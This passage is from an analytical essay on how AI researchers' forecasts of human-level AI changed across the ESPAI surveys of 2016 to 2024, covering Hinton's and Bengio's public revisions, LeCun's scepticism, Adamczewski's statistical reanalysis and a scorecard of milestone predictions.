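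By the time of the NLP survey in spring 2022, GPT-3 was two years old and Google had just announced a still larger model, PaLM, so respondents had heard a great deal from people who believed in scaling. Researchers in 2016 might have guessed that far fewer of their colleagues believed in it, and a norm of scepticism could have been strong then and weak six years later. But the ESPAI median was still 2060 in summer 2022, so if the norm had already weakened, something else must have been keeping the forecasts late.

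## Early 2023: prominent researchers revise in public

Within a year of the summer 2022 survey, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people in machine learning, said publicly that they had been wrong about when human-level AI would arrive. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun did not change his mind. Survey medians show that opinion moved, but only people who changed their minds can explain why they hadn't done so earlier.

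### The old and new estimates

Hinton left Google and explained why in the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, he said that he and most people had thought machines smarter than humans were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His new estimate was five to 20 years, though in an interview carried by Technology Times he would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. This forecast was wider as well as earlier, because he had lost confidence that such machines were a long way off.

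Analytics India Magazine reports that in a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. That puts his median at about 2044, close to the 2047 median of the October 2023 survey, although "smarter than people" is not the same target as HLMI. His old range, counted from 2023, is 2053 to 2073, which includes the earlier survey median of 2060. So his forecasts were fairly ordinary both before and after he changed his mind.

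Bengio changed his forecast for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence". If he meant a 90% interval, he left only a 10% chance that it would not arrive between 2028 and 2043. Someone who has just learned that he was badly wrong about a date has reason to widen his range, as Hinton did, but Bengio made his much narrower.

### New results

Both men cited the new language models. Bengio had spent years trying to get neural networks to reason deliberately, and his papers had argued that existing designs lacked something necessary for it. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two, he was surprised to find its command of language more and more impressive. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computation,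 training and data. According to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio appears to have revised his forecast honestly. He had a specific technical reason for expecting a long wait, and he saw evidence against it. He also had some evidence that others lacked, because he had worked for over two years on a training method that he thought might close the remaining gap.

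Hinton's use of the evidence is harder to assess. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* names GPT-4 as the main reason he changed his mind, and quotes his advice to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and project the difference forward. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, so he could have seen much of that trend well before 2023, and if it was his reason, he was late to act on it.

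### Digital and biological computation

According to Time's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton had also always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that making them more like it would improve them. He told The Spectator that he had held this belief for "49 of the 50 years" he had worked on the subject. It gave him a reason to expect a long wait, since nobody knew how the brain learns.

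He set out the alternative in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023. According to his abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a digital computer uses a lot of energy and needs precise manufacturing, but the same program runs identically on any machine. A system could use far less power if it exploited the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does on about 30 watts, but what it learned would then work only on that hardware. One person's pattern of connections would be useless in another person's head, so people have to teach one another slowly, in words.

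Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different text, work out how their connections should change, and then all adopt the combined changes. Hinton compared this, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. Bengio puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reciting GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 2,300 years.

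Hinton's argument also relied on size. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, almost 600 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. Yet models hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, Hinton said at a conference that Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He concluded that digital systems might already learn better than the brain and only needed to be larger.

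Little of this was new in 2023. Engineers had long known that they could copy a digital model exactly, and copying mainly affects how far AI might surpass people after it matches them. The comparison of size and knowledge is relevant to when AI might match people, but it is loose, because an encyclopedia also contains more facts than any person knows, and HLMI requires machines that can perform tasks.

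Hinton's description of the old view is more useful for judging the claim about norms. He recalled that people had "always assumed" the brain was best. An assumption like that can spread through an information cascade, or persist because the brain was the only working example of general intelligence, even if nobody fears looking foolish. Hinton was also an unlikely conformist, since he had stuck with neural networks in the 1970s while his thesis adviser urged him every week to change his approach.

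### Social pressure and self-image

If norms sustained the old forecasts, researchers who changed their minds might recall believing or repeating late dates because of what colleagues would think. Neither man says this, though both describe other kinds of pressure.

Hinton told The Spectator that anyone who works for an organisation inevitably censors themselves. In a post on 1 May, reproduced in Hypebeast's *“Godfather of AI” Resigns From Role At Google*, he said that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google. His case shows that what a researcher says in public can lag behind what he thinks. But he felt this pressure after he had changed his mind, so it cannot explain why he had earlier expected human-level AI to arrive late.

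Bengio had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* by 2019. He understood its argument about losing control of superhuman AI but kept "somehow looking the other way". He blames this on people's wish to see themselves as good, which is strong in those who have built a career and an identity on their research. Even in 2023, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry.

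This bias concerns danger rather than dates, but the two were connected. Bengio had accepted arguments common among AI researchers, including that human-level AI was so far off, and probably so different from current systems, that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. A person who would rather not worry has a motive to accept a late date without checking it. Bengio does not say that he did this, but his account is the closest either man comes to supporting the claim.

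Bengio's essay also describes a more respectable norm, scientific caution. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection that Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%, thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Scientists are right to avoid claims they can't support, but this habit can make a 10% chance sound like no chance. For this reason, researchers who privately gave early human-level AI a small but real chance could have sounded dismissive in public without being timid or dishonest.

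### Researchers who held their position

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, saw the same models as his two fellow laureates. In October 2026 he still had no fear of human extinction, according to the title of Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world.

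LeCun bases his argument on a calculation that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, or about 115 terabytes in total. A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

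The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Much of what the eye sends is the same as what it sent a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up with human intelligence. The conclusion also has little bearing on models trained on images and other data as well as text.

LeCun has a better argument, based on what machines still cannot do. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that does tasks without any training. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world is much harder to predict.

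The 2016 survey respondents had expected the reverse, with robots folding laundry decades before machines proved publishable theorems. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so if LeCun is right about the physical world, it could still be some way off. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, builds the alternative, but deference to his peers is a poor explanation for it because he now disagrees with much of the industry.

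Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied AI and human thought for four decades, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not think or reason as people do, and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does. People who pass a difficult exam can usually do related work, but a model may pass for reasons that don't carry over to that work. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) and Mitchell discussed an AI test that both had once liked but now had mixed feelings about. Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to infer human-level AI from test scores, but it is not a reason to expect a late date, because the survey definitions concern what machines can do, not how they do it.

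By November 2026 the disagreement between many sceptics and people who expected superintelligence soon had narrowed. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, writes that their strongest arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, but not the direction.

### How far to trust the accounts

Journalists disagree about when Hinton changed his mind. Time dates his "slow eureka moment" to February 2023. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, summarising the *New York Times*, puts the change in 2022. Noema links it to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to a forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he still largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios in a CBS interview that spring. A gradual change could fit all of this, but GPT-4 could not have caused a realization in February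 unless he had seen it before its release.

Hinton's earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years and Bengio's of "decades to centuries" are both recollections, given after they had changed their minds. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, as some researchers apparently did after GPT-3. But people describing a change of mind may instead exaggerate how much their views moved.

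Forecasts written down at the time avoid this problem. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists dated forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, a less famous researcher who left OpenAI and led the scenario *AI 2027*. His median was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August, around 2030 in November, and December 2030 in January 2026. The entries don't all use the same milestone, but he attributed the change to progress being somewhat slower than in his scenario. He had also credited a conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he largely shared.

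Kokotajlo, who was very worried about AI, moved his forecast later several times in a row, which could mean that disappointing news kept arriving or that he under-reacted to it at first. In November 2026, his team moved its forecasts much earlier, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo might have remembered these revisions as a single change of mind.

The researchers who speak publicly are also a selected group. A newspaper has little reason to interview one whose forecast moved from 2060 to 2055 or never changed, so the number of public reversals is almost no guide to how common reversals were among researchers.

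A famous reversal can change other people's forecasts. Allyn (2023), in *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, played a recording of the rapper Snoop Dogg telling a conference in Beverly Hills that "the old dude that created AI" had said it was not safe. Machine learning researchers had surely heard about Hinton's warning too, months before the October survey. It was reasonable for them to give his opinion some weight, because he knew more about neural networks than most of them did. It would be herding only if they gave it too much weight. The two best-known reversals, Hinton's and Bengio's, were not fully independent either, since Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why superhuman AI would follow automatically from human-level AI.

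## The 2022 and 2023 surveys: the median moves thirteen years earlier

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. During those months OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

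Changes in the survey itself explain almost none of the thirteen-year shift. It is harder to tell how sound the respondents' earlier judgment was, because striking new models appeared at the same time as a change in what people could respectably say about AI.

### The two surveys side by side

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August. It reports contacting about 4,270 people, a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and receiving 738 replies (17%).

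In October 2023 the team added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to those two conferences and wrote to everyone it could find who had published in any of the six in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which 1,003 people were offered $50 to take part and another 1,003 were offered nothing. The paid group replied at a higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

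The table gives the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues report for HLMI, which covers every task, and for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| People who answered about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
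| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Only the 50% date for HLMI stayed the same between 2016 and 2022. The 10% date for HLMI moved four years later, and the 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later. All four dates moved earlier in 2023, but the 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were still slightly later than in 2016.

The FAOL median is unstable because the combined curve is almost flat where it crosses 50%, so a small change in average opinion moves the date by decades. The 48-year drop in 2023 therefore reflects a shift in opinion not much larger than the one behind the 13-year drop for HLMI. The median wait shrank by a little over a third in both cases, from 142 years to 93 for FAOL and from 38 to 24 for HLMI.

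The 2016 respondents gave HLMI roughly a 7% chance of arriving by 2022. When it didn't arrive, a consistent forecaster who had learned nothing else would have had to spread that 7% over later years. With linear interpolation between the published points, this moves the 10% date from 2025 to about 2030 and the 50% date from 2061 to about 2064. The 2022 respondents gave 2029 and 2060. Their forecasts look consistent with six years of mildly encouraging news, which moved the median perhaps four years earlier than it would otherwise have been. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37.

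Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less in 2023. Of the 32 milestones in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and on average they moved one year earlier. Of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 and three had earlier ones. Some of the later dates were unavoidable, since the team kept every task in the survey whether or not AI could already do it. If the 2016 respondents had expected AI to do a task by 2021, the 2023 respondents could only name a later year.

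Of the four named occupations, the forecast changed most for AI research, the respondents' own field. AI Impacts reports that the 2023 respondents expected AI research to be fully automated 25 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had. AI research was also the only one of the four with an earlier date than in the 2016 survey.

### Changes in who answered

The wider pool of venues, the most obvious explanation for the earlier median, seems to account for little of the change. If researchers from the four new venues had brought the median down, the median for those who published at NeurIPS or ICML should have stayed near 2060. That group made up 58% of the 2023 sample, and its HLMI median differed from the newcomers' by about three months. The two groups' FAOL medians differed by about six years, far less than the 48-year drop in the FAOL median.

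Non-response is a more serious worry, because about 85% of the people contacted in each year did not respond. For the 2023 survey, the team looked up public profiles of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps could bias the 2047 figure, though most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant association with forecasts. But people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier, so having too few of them would make the median slightly too late.

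Non-response would have to work very differently in the two years, though, to produce a thirteen-year shift. ChatGPT may have made enthusiasts keener to answer a survey about AI, but the response rate was slightly lower in 2023, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the $50 payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022, but this difference matters little for the forecast dates. The questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opens with the HLMI and FAOL questions, so most people who gave up had already answered them. In both years, about 90% of respondents gave usable answers to at least one of these questions.

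Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that people with an ideological stake in the subject did not dominate the sample. It also means that most forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely and could have changed their answers by a decade after one impressive demonstration.

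The team made two other changes in 2023 that could matter. It altered the order and flow of some questions, and the paper reports no test of the effect. It also replaced answers of "never" with 100 million years, whereas in 2022 it had used the longest wait that anyone else gave. The second change could only make the 2023 forecast later, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made no difference.

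### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The 2047 date also depends on how the team combined thousands of answers. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. In December 2024 Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 data that varied both steps and questioned the choice of headline.

The fitted curves match some people's answers badly. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. This happens because the team's fitting method treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, even though it changes the odds far more near 99%. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. He replaced the curves with ones that pass exactly through all three points in each answer, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

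The choice between mean and median made much more difference. For the near future, a few enthusiasts pull the mean of everyone's probabilities well above the median, which is the middle answer. For the far future, a few people who think HLMI may never come pull the mean below the median, which is already close to 100%. In every case Adamczewski checked, the median gave later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

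He also considered averaging the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives more weight to extreme answers. Two people who say 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. Averaging the odds geometrically gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. He could not use this method directly, because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result. He therefore capped the extreme answers, and found that capping them at 10% and 90% gives roughly the same result as the original method. The original method thus in effect ignores how far answers fall below 10% or above 90%, which is a lot of opinion to ignore when the survey explicitly asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

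Adamczewski's last change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, since the two questions are nearly the same. The table compares his preferred result with the results of the original method, which gives 2110 for FAOL in his rerun and 2116 in the published paper.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
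| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of exact-fitting curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known one, a gap twice as large as the thirteen-year shift between the surveys. His 80% date is earlier than either of the dates above it. Pooling two sets of answers could not produce such an early date on its own, so it must come from taking the median, which ignores how far away the most sceptical respondents put the event.

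He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in pooling the questions, so 2073 should not simply replace 2047. He is most confident that analyses should show how widely respondents disagreed, and he advises against quoting a single year. The middle half of respondents put the chance that AI could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 at between 1% and 60%.

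Writers still quote one date, usually the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the paper and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. A reader of this literature would learn that researchers expect human-level AI in 2047, but not that they said 2116 when asked about jobs.

### How much the shift depends on the method

Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 data, so his pooled forecast of 2073 has no 2022 counterpart, and comparing it with the 2022 HLMI forecast of 2060 would be a mistake. Both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts moved earlier between the two surveys, so a pooled forecast calculated the same way for both years would presumably have moved earlier too.

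Grace and colleagues also checked the shift without fitting curves, by comparing how many years respondents expected to wait for a 50% chance of HLMI. After dropping the most extreme answers at both ends, they found that the average wait was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. This test covers only the half of respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities. In both surveys, the team assigned the two question formats at random and in equal numbers, so a change in their mix cannot have caused the shift.

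The typical raw answers from 2016 and 2023 show the same shift. Respondents gave dates in the first two rows and probabilities in the last three.

| Question about HLMI | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

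The surveys were seven years apart, so someone who kept to the same date would have answered 40 years in the first and 33 in the second. The typical answer in the second was 20 years, thirteen fewer than 33. Among people who gave probabilities, the typical date for a 30% chance of HLMI also moved thirteen years earlier, from 2056 to 2043.

In the combined forecast, the 10% date was two years later in 2023 than in 2016, but in the raw answers the typical respondent's 10% date moved three years earlier, from 2031 to 2028. The two differ because the few people with the earliest dates dominate the early part of an averaged curve, and they had little room to move earlier. The 2023 shift came from ordinary respondents who had expected a long wait.

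### What the new models could have taught people

The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists events between the surveys. Besides ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft released a chatbot in Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, many prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and governments began to discuss regulation. The products were evidence of what machines could do, while the letter and the statement mostly made it more acceptable to talk about the subject.

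A thirteen-year shift takes less evidence than one might think. Interpolating linearly between the 2022 dates gives HLMI about a one in three chance of arriving by 2047. In 2023 that chance was one in two. This doubles the odds, which is the right response to evidence that is twice as likely if HLMI is coming by 2047 as it is if HLMI is coming later. GPT-4 could easily have been evidence of that strength. The premise that people with good reasons for saying 2060 would not have moved so far in a year is therefore weak, because one surprising result could have moved them that far if their uncertainty was wide.

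If respondents were reacting to the new models, their forecasts should have changed most for the things the models had become good at. Among people who gave dates, the table shows how much earlier the date for an even chance of each outcome was in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. A negative number means the date moved later.

| Outcome | Years earlier in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
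| Full automation of AI research | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that nobody has settled | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Full automation of truck driving | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |

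Seven of the 32 milestones moved by a statistically significant amount, and chance alone would produce one or two such changes. All seven moved earlier, and five involve language or speech. Forecasts for truck driving, laundry and most games stayed about the same. If researchers had only become more excited about AI in general, their forecasts for robots would probably have moved earlier too. They had recently watched chatbots write working code, which may be why their forecasts for their own job changed so much.

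The theorem forecast is harder to explain. In 2023 respondents still thought AI was 22 years away from proving publishable theorems. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so it is odd that HLMI got closer if the hardest tasks on the list did not.

Respondents may have answered the HLMI question from a general impression, without connecting it to particular tasks. Or they may have allowed in 2022 for some obstacle that was not on the list, such as the missing ingredient for reasoning that Bengio believed in until 2023. A respondent who dropped such a belief would give an earlier date for HLMI without changing the date for theorems. In 2023 the HLMI median was only two years after the theorem forecast, so by then respondents were allowing for very little beyond the hard tasks they could name.

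### Whether the subject had become respectable

The rival explanation is that researchers could have foreseen this from published results, but took it seriously only when a popular product and some famous people made the subject respectable.

The answers about danger hardly changed, although they should have if respectability were the main cause, because talk of human extinction was the least respectable part of the subject and the part the open letters addressed most directly. The median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in all three surveys, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. About 55% of the 2023 respondents thought that public concern about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research, compared with 59% a year earlier.

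Attitudes to safety shifted before the HLMI date did. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the median HLMI date barely changed. The share then rose only to 70% in 2023, when the median date moved thirteen years earlier. The loosening of a single norm would not easily produce that sequence. There could have been separate norms about danger and about dates, but the norm about dates would then have had to weaken within months in an anonymous questionnaire, where respondents had little to fear from breaking it.

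One survey answer does fit a weakening norm. In 2023, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive, down from more than half in 2016. But the share would also have fallen if researchers had merely noticed, during a year of public argument, how much their colleagues disagreed.

There is better support for the charge that researchers ignored published results. GPT-3 was two years old by the 2022 survey, and Google announced Minerva's mathematics score while the survey was open. Forecasts of when AI could write a bestselling novel show how little effect the earlier models had. In 2019, when the best public language model was GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of writing one by 2034. The 2023 forecast was about 2030, and AI Impacts says the expected wait had more than halved in a year, which puts the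 2022 forecast at 2036 or later. The 2019 and 2022 surveys used different wording, so they are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that GPT-3 brought the date forward.

This looks like under-reaction, and inattention is enough to explain it. The respondents came from every part of machine learning, and someone who works on robot control or optimization theory can have a successful career without trying a language model. Researchers in natural language processing were much closer to the evidence, and in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, most of them already saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI. ChatGPT was free and took a minute to try, so everyone else could see for themselves. The share of respondents who thought progress in their own area had sped up during their careers was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so most of the surprise probably came from outside their own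 areas.

Some of the evidence was new, however. Nobody outside the laboratories could have tried GPT-4 in 2022, and Bengio, who knew the earlier models well, still found it a marked improvement. The thirteen-year shift therefore probably combines a reasonable response to new models with a late response to old ones, and the surveys don't show how much of each. AI Impacts did not run a survey in the winter of 2022 to 2023, when researchers could use ChatGPT but had not yet read the open letters or heard Hinton's warning. Answers from those months would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the letters and the warning.

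## 2024 to 2026: milestone forecasts come due

In 2023 machine learning researchers still expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, but it took three. Researchers in 2016 had expected a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but none had appeared by the end of 2025. The ESPAI respondents expected slower progress than occurred in mathematics, language and code, and faster progress than occurred on at least one physical task.

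### The Millennium problems

AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's title also describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' forecasts had moved earlier again.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. In September 2026, the month in which AI Impacts published the forecast, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved another,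 the Riemann hypothesis.

A median date alone isn't enough to tell how surprised a forecaster should be when the event comes early. A rough estimate can assume that the chance is the same every year. If the median wait is m years, the chance of an arrival within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m). With a median wait of about 30 years, the chance of a solution within 21 months is 4%. Most people who expect a long wait would give the first two years a lower chance than that, so 4% probably overstates the chance the respondents would have given.

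Experts who answered a similar question about half a year later were less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The panel's 339 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Again assuming a constant yearly chance, that means even odds by about 2036 and a 6% chance in any one year, compared with a yearly chance of 2.3% for the ESPAI respondents. Some of the difference is because substantially helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it.

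The panel was also divided. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of its experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. A 30% chance by 2040 corresponds to even odds by about 2054, so the panel's sceptical quarter roughly agreed with the typical ESPAI respondent.

Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he gave only a 7% chance to a solution by December 2027. He reasonably expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the field, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

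### Eight milestones

Scoring the other milestones takes some judgment. The 2016 survey asked when a task would become feasible for a leading lab, which nobody can observe directly. The first public demonstration is observable, but it may come after the task became feasible.

Some milestones have been clearly demonstrated. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a high-school test that includes essays. In November 2025 China's DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics paper, on which the best student had scored 90. That paper had been public for almost a year, so the solutions could have been in the model's training data. But Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had already scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result, on the new problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad,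 according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

Other milestones need more interpretation. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that by 2028 AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it without help. Epoch AI describes RE-Bench as a set of open-ended machine learning problems, one of which is fine-tuning GPT-2. The best model's average score on RE-Bench reached 1.13 in 2025, where 1 is the level of human experts. The models start from working code, and the 2025 average covers only five of the seven problems, so the score is good evidence, but not quite a demonstration, that AI had reached the milestone.

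| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by about | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2022 | 2027 | 2023 at the latest | Programmers' everyday use of GPT-4 |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 | Probably 2025 | RE-Bench, from Epoch AI |
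| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeek's score on the 2024 paper |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 2059 | 2026 | Hundreds of open problems solved, from Todd |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | 2054 | 2026 | Navier–Stokes, from Todd |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 | Robot makers' demonstrations, slower than a person |
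| Fully automate truck driving | 2016 | 2027 | Open | Driverless trucks on only a few routes |

Six of the eight milestones came early, but this count overstates how much the researchers underestimated progress. As of 2026, a milestone forecast for 2050 can only have come early or still be open, and the open ones don't attract attention. For example, the 2016 respondents expected it to take until about 2034 for a program to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played, and that forecast doesn't look wrong yet. Only two of the 2016 forecasts in the table have reached their dates, and one of those milestones came early and the other is late. The truck-driving forecast is not due until 2027.

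The probabilities give a fairer test. In 2016 the typical respondent who gave probabilities put the Putnam and theorem milestones at 5% each within ten years. The Putnam milestone arrived in time. The ten years ended in June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes solution. These two outcomes and the Millennium problems all depend on AI becoming good at mathematics, so together they count as little more than one miss, and one event that was given a 5% chance is weak evidence against the forecasts. It counts more against the researchers that in 2023, a year after Minerva, they left the theorem forecast essentially unchanged.

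The forecast for Python code is odd for a different reason. The 2022 respondents put a program that could write a simple sorting algorithm five years in the future, although programmers had been using GitHub's Copilot, which completes code from a description, since 2021. The survey's task was harder than it sounds, because the system would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Some respondents may have read the question strictly, and others may not have tried Copilot.

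The laundry forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, putting the milestone too early, and the experts cannot blame a lack of research on the problem. By 2025, many company videos showed robots folding laundry, but slowly. Respondents could still defend the forecast by the survey's definition of feasibility, since a rich lab could perhaps have built the robot by 2022 had it cared enough. No evidence could settle that, which is a defect in the question. The truck forecast still has a year to run. Driverless trucks began commercial runs on Texas highways in 2025, but the survey asked about machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than truck drivers.

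The researchers seem to have misjudged which abilities were hard, as most people would have. Reluctance to believe in fast progress doesn't explain all the errors, because a norm against sounding like a believer in AI would have made forecasts too late for robotics as well as for theorem proving.

### Forecasts of test scores

LEAP also asked its panel about benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published his own forecasts alongside the results.

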